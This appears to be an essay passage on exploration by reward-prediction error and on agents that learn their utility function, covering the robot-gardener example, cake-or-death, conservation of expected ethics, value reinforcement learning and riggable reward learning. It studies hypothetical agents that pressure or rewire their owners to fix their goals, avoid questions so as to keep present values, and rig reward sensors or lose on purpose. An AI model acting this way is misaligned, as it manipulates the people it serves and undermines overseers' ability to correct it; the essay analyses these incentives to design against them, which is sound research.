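Parker and Sheppard (2025), in *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use the signed error, so only good surprises attract the program. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinarily such a program would explore by occasionally acting at random, but theirs favours actions whose most recent error was high. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

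e^(latest error / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the preference stronger. If two actions had latest errors of 2 and −2 and τ is 2, the program picks the first 88% of the time when it explores.

They tested it on a set of ten slot machines, one paying 10 on average and the others 5 or less. After 1,000 plays, it was averaging 7.2 per play, compared with 6.5 for random exploration. In a small maze with a poor exit nearby and a better one farther away, it usually found the better exit, whereas random exploration averaged a net loss. It also learned a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, while the comparison program learned almost nothing in 400 attempts. The two methods tied on a task of swinging up a jointed arm.

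In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) base their method on the unsigned error, which ignores whether a surprise was good or bad. They train one policy to earn reward and another to find large errors, and combine the two during training. An unsigned error is never negative, so a policy that maximized the sum of its errors would gain by delaying the end of an episode, as the circling bicycle did. To avoid this, they train the second policy to seek the largest single discounted error instead of the sum.

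They tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, each with three kinds of reward. The method made little difference when rewards guided every step, and seemed to help somewhat when only reaching the goal was rewarded. The clearest gains came when every action was also penalized, which encourages an agent to do nothing. In one such task, balancing a pendulum, no run of the standard program Soft Actor-Critic reached the goal without the method. The method roughly doubles the computing needed.

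Random rewards affect signed and unsigned errors differently. Suppose an action pays 0 or 100 on a fair coin flip, and the agent has correctly learned to expect 50. The signed error is 50 or −50 and averages zero, so an agent guided by that average is no longer drawn to the action. The unsigned error is 50 every time, and further learning doesn't reduce it. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that their exploring policy might get stuck on such an action.

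Parker and Sheppard's program can also get stuck, because it uses the latest error instead of an average. With τ at 10, a lucky flip makes the program about 148 times as likely to explore flipping again as to explore an action whose latest error was zero. With τ at 100, it is only 1.6 times as likely. Parker and Sheppard warn that highly variable rewards may trap exploration if τ is too low.

Gershman prefers the signed error because an agent that seeks every kind of surprise may spend much of its time in states that are worse than it expected. But bad surprises also carry information. If an agent values a place at 10 and it is really worth 0, the signed error steers the agent away, while the unsigned error draws it back until it has corrected the estimate. Using the signed error may lose little information in Parker and Sheppard's method, because part of the program picks the action with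 the highest estimate, so the program will try an overrated action and correct its estimate.

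## When the utility function itself is being learned

Every agent discussed so far has had a fixed utility function, even when it deceived itself about how much utility to expect. Designers often can't write down a suitable function, so some researchers have proposed agents that start with several candidates and learn from people which one is right. Such an agent weights each candidate by the probability that it is right. The conservation property doesn't automatically hold for these weights, because the agent may be able to influence the evidence that determines them.

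Suppose a robot gardener can plant either vegetables or flowers. Planting vegetables is worth 10 if its owner wants vegetables, and planting flowers is worth 30 if the owner wants flowers. Planting the one the owner doesn't want is worth 0. The robot gives each candidate utility function a weight of 0.5. Planting flowers without asking is worth 0.5 · 30 = 15. If the robot asks and gets an honest answer, it can plant what the owner wants, which is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 30 = 20.

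The robot could also pressure the owner into saying "flowers". If the designer defines the right utility function as whichever one the owner names, and the robot scores each plan by the weights it will hold at the end, this plan gives flowers a weight of 1 and scores 30. The robot therefore prefers pressuring the owner to asking honestly, and would give up as many as 10 points to do so.

If the robot instead treats the owner's wish as a fact that was settled before it acted, like the oil under the driller's site, a forced answer tells it nothing. Its weights stay at 0.5, it plants flowers, and the plan is worth 15. Asking honestly is now the best option. The requirement that removes the incentive is

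E[later weight of u | a] = present weight of u

for every candidate u and every action a. Conditioning on a fact that the robot can't change meets this requirement automatically. A rule that sets the weights from whatever the owner ends up saying may not, so the designer has to build the requirement in.

The problem does not show up in the robot's valuation of its plan. A robot that plans to force the answer values its plan at 30 from the start and still values it at 30 after the owner answers. However, its weight on flowers predictably rises from 0.5 to 1.

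The direction of the incentive depends on how the designer scales the candidate utility functions. Because units of utility are arbitrary, the designer could multiply the vegetable scores by 4. Vegetables would then be worth up to 40, and the robot would have an incentive to force the opposite answer.

### Cake or death

The post *Cake, or death!* uses a thought experiment to distinguish two ways this kind of learning can go wrong. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 unit of utility if it is the right thing to value. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which is right without losing any utility.

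In the naive version, the agent uses its present weights to judge what it will do after the programmer answers. If the programmer says "cake", it will make one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an agent with this flaw will generally resist changes to its values.

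We can fix the flaw by scoring each outcome with the weights the agent will hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and the agent asks.

However, this fix leaves the agent open to a subtler version of the problem. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will lead to one cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to hear the answer. This happens because its weights change when it hears the answer, but not when it works out what the answer would be. By contrast, a driller who was certain that a report would be unfavourable would lower her estimate before reading it.

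Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics, by analogy with the conservation of expected evidence. The rule is that no action may change the expected weight of any candidate, which is the same requirement that removed the gardener's incentive. The agent can still learn, since an honest answer may move a weight from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers the two moves equally likely. Once it knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking.

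The rule doesn't cover statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent gives cakes and deaths a weight of 0.5 each. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it chooses. It plans to make three of the easier one, which is worth 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to tell it that the right choice is the harder one. If it listens, it will make one of those, which is worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet listening doesn't change the expected weights, which stay at 0.5 because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder.

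Listening does change the weights given a further fact. If deaths are easier, for example, listening lowers the weight on deaths from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover every fact h:

E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h)

An agent that knows what the source would say must then believe it already. It expects 1 whether or not it listens.

### Desire reflection

Philosophers had already discussed a similar principle. Ryan Carey pointed out the connection in a comment on *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, a 2016 post by Armstrong. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His principle of desire reflection extends van Fraassen's idea from beliefs to desires. If D(A) is how desirable an option A is to someone, then

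D now (A) = E[D later (A)]

The principle allows people's tastes to change. In an example from the published version of *No Regrets*, you can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if you know that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

The gardener values planting flowers at 15. After an honest answer, it will value planting them at 30 or 0, which averages 15, as desire reflection requires. After a forced answer, it will value planting them at 30, so the plan to force the answer violates desire reflection. Desire reflection is Arntzenius's standard for rational people, whereas conservation of expected ethics is an instruction to designers.

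Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory violates desire reflection and that standard causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, does not. His example is a Newcomb problem with $1 in a visible box and either $10 or nothing in an opaque one. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, evidential decision theory values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2. But if someone later sees what is in the opaque box and doesn't remember what she chose, she will hope she took both, whether the box holds $10 or nothing.

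Schwarz replies in *Desire Reflection* that such regret can be rational, and that the example doesn't need a predictor. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning $1,000, and someone without a ticket has a 0.01% chance of winning because of a clerical error. Mary buys a ticket, then forgets whether she did. Whether she learns that she won or that she lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 better off. She can foresee this, yet buying the ticket was clearly right.

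Mary's case doesn't threaten the conservation property, which applies to the plan she is carrying out. Buying is worth $499 to her beforehand and either $999 or −$1 afterwards, which averages $499. The value she assigns to not buying rises from about $0.10 to an average of about $500, because she judges it using news that depends on her having bought. Schwarz rejects the principle about averages but keeps a conditional one, closer to van Fraassen's original: given that you will later desire something to degree x, you should desire it to degree x now.

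### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that has to conserve the weights it gives to candidate utility functions. Everitt and Hutter designed it to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. The agent treats the reward as evidence about a person's true utility function. After observing a reward r in a state s, it keeps only the candidates u for which u(s) = r.

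This change alone does not affect the agent's choices. Every surviving candidate gives the state a value of r, so the agent's expected utility after observing the reward is always r. The agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as a reward-maximising agent would.

In one example, a chess-playing agent has two candidate utility functions. The first, with a weight of 2/3, gives losing a utility of −1, and the second, with a weight of 1/3, gives it a utility of 1. Both give a neutral position a utility of 0. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second candidate fits the evidence, so the agent scores 1.

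To block this, the agent makes two predictions about the reward in each state:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe a reward of r, allowing for any tampering.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives the state a value of r. It equals the total weight of the candidates for which u(s) = r.

The agent may take an action only if its predictions of the observed reward and the true utility match in every state the action might lead to. Losing with a fixed sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to the true utility being 1.

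If C(u) is a candidate's present weight and C(u | s, r) its weight after the reward, then for any permitted action

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The weights are therefore conserved on average, and the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states and candidates. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

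Everitt and Hutter also tested the design on a toy problem with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest reward. With most settings, the new agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that acted repeatedly could maximise the last formula directly, updating the weights between steps. But Everitt and Hutter warn that it would try to avoid learning so that its future selves would keep its present goals, as in the naive version of cake or death.

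The test also misses some tampering, because it compares only the overall probabilities of the rewards. Suppose the robot gardener plants flowers and then observes its owner's satisfaction, which is equally likely to be 30 or 0. A sensor that swaps the two figures would teach the robot the opposite of the truth, but it passes the test because it also reports each figure half the time.

If the weights were unequal, the swap would be detectable. In the chess example, a sensor that inverted the rewards for losing would report a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Everitt and Hutter list this inverted sensor as permitted, which seems to conflict with their own definition. They acknowledge that their theorem removes the incentive to tamper but does not rule out tampering, and they assume that an agent won't tamper with its sensors by accident.

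### Conserved weights and lost information

Armstrong makes a similar objection to conservation of expected ethics itself. An agent could build a machine that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite, without changing the expected weights.

The table compares the gardener's options. The third column shows how the robot would score each plan using its later weights, and the last shows the plan's value according to what the owner wanted before the robot interfered.

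| Action | Expected later weight on flowers | Robot's score | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant flowers without asking | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask honestly | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Force the answer "flowers" | 1 | 30 | 15 |
| Rewire the owner by coin flip | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Rewire the owner to say the opposite | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

After a coin flip, the robot plants what the owner originally wanted only half the time, so the plan is really worth 0.5 · 20 = 10. Conservation of expected ethics rules out forcing the answer, but the robot is still indifferent between asking honestly and either kind of rewiring. It would choose rewiring if that took slightly less effort. Desire reflection has the same gap, because after a coin flip the robot is also equally likely to value planting flowers at 30 or 0.

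The stronger rule, which covers every fact, can exclude both machines. Let h be the fact that the owner originally wanted flowers. Given h, an honest question leads to a weight of 1 on flowers, the coin flip leads to an average of 0.5, and the reversal leads to 0. At most one of these can equal the robot's current weight given h. If the designer wants the rule to allow honest questions, that weight has to be 1, which makes the right utility function depend on a fact about the owner that the robot's actions can't change.

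### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this distinction into two formal properties. They study agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Their reward functions score complete histories, so they play the same role as utility functions. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given the complete history h. The average reward function after that history is

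e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R

A process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. The average reward function is then a martingale whatever the agent does. If the agent's choice of policy can shift the expected value, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, so that the agent only has to find out which environment it is in:

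P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because P(R | μ) is fixed and no policy can shift the expected values of the probabilities P(μ | h), which are ordinary beliefs about a fact that the agent can't change.

Their main example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whatever goal that parent names. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. What kind of process this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

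- **Uninfluenceable:** The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely. Asking one of them reveals which answer both would give.
- **Unriggable but influenceable:** All four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent doesn't shift the average. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice determines which goal is right.
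- **Riggable:** The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so picks a career by picking a parent.

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 0.5 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent switches and then loses.

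Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. This doesn't make the unriggable process safe, because the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, one equivalent process assigns the following reward function when both would say "banker":

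1.5 · (banker reward) − 0.5 · (doctor reward)

Nobody would have chosen a goal that penalises success as a doctor.

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 on both scales. The child still asks her, because a reward of 9 as a banker is higher than a reward of 1 as a doctor. Yet if we hold either scale fixed, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that every possible result of the policy is worse, by every candidate reward function, than every possible result of some other policy.

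"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward by choosing an action that scores lower than an alternative on every candidate reward function. It also proves that a process is riggable if and only if we could relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice. If two actions lead to different expected reward functions, we can choose the relabelling so that the first action scores 1 less than the second on every candidate but moves the agent to a reward function on which it scores 2 more. The agent then takes the first action and comes out 1 ahead by its own score.

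### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of instructions in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what was written. If the instructions will go into the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write them itself. If it has to maximise the reward function that someone would have written had the agent never been turned on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

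In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the right reward function is the one that the agent would have learned by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) · P(R | h)

If the robot gardener's default policy is to ask honestly, forcing an answer or rewiring the owner by coin flip reveals nothing about what the owner would have said. The robot would then plant flowers, for an expected utility of 15. Asking honestly gives an expected utility of 20, so the robot prefers to ask. The reversing machine has to work out what the owner would have said before it can reverse the answer. The robot needs only that information, so the rewiring is pointless.

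The formula works for any default policy, including a bad one. If the default policy forced the answer "flowers", the robot would be certain from the start that flowers were right.

Another method adds a compensating term to the reward function after each action, much as Armstrong's correction term compensates an agent for news. This makes any process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable. The resulting combination can also give a candidate a negative weight, as in the banker's formula above.

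Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid world based on the child's question. Money lies one step north of the starting square and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the researchers took her answer as the correct one. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned:

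| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walks back for the money, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second, the standard agent avoids both parents, because either would tell it to become a doctor, and takes the money while its weights are still equal. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, although his answer gives no information about what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent was almost bound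 to do better in this comparison, since its own learning process defined the correct answer, but the results show how much an agent can lose by scoring itself with weights it can influence.

The repair requires the designer to define "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may want that ability to correct their own mistakes, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence the corrections.
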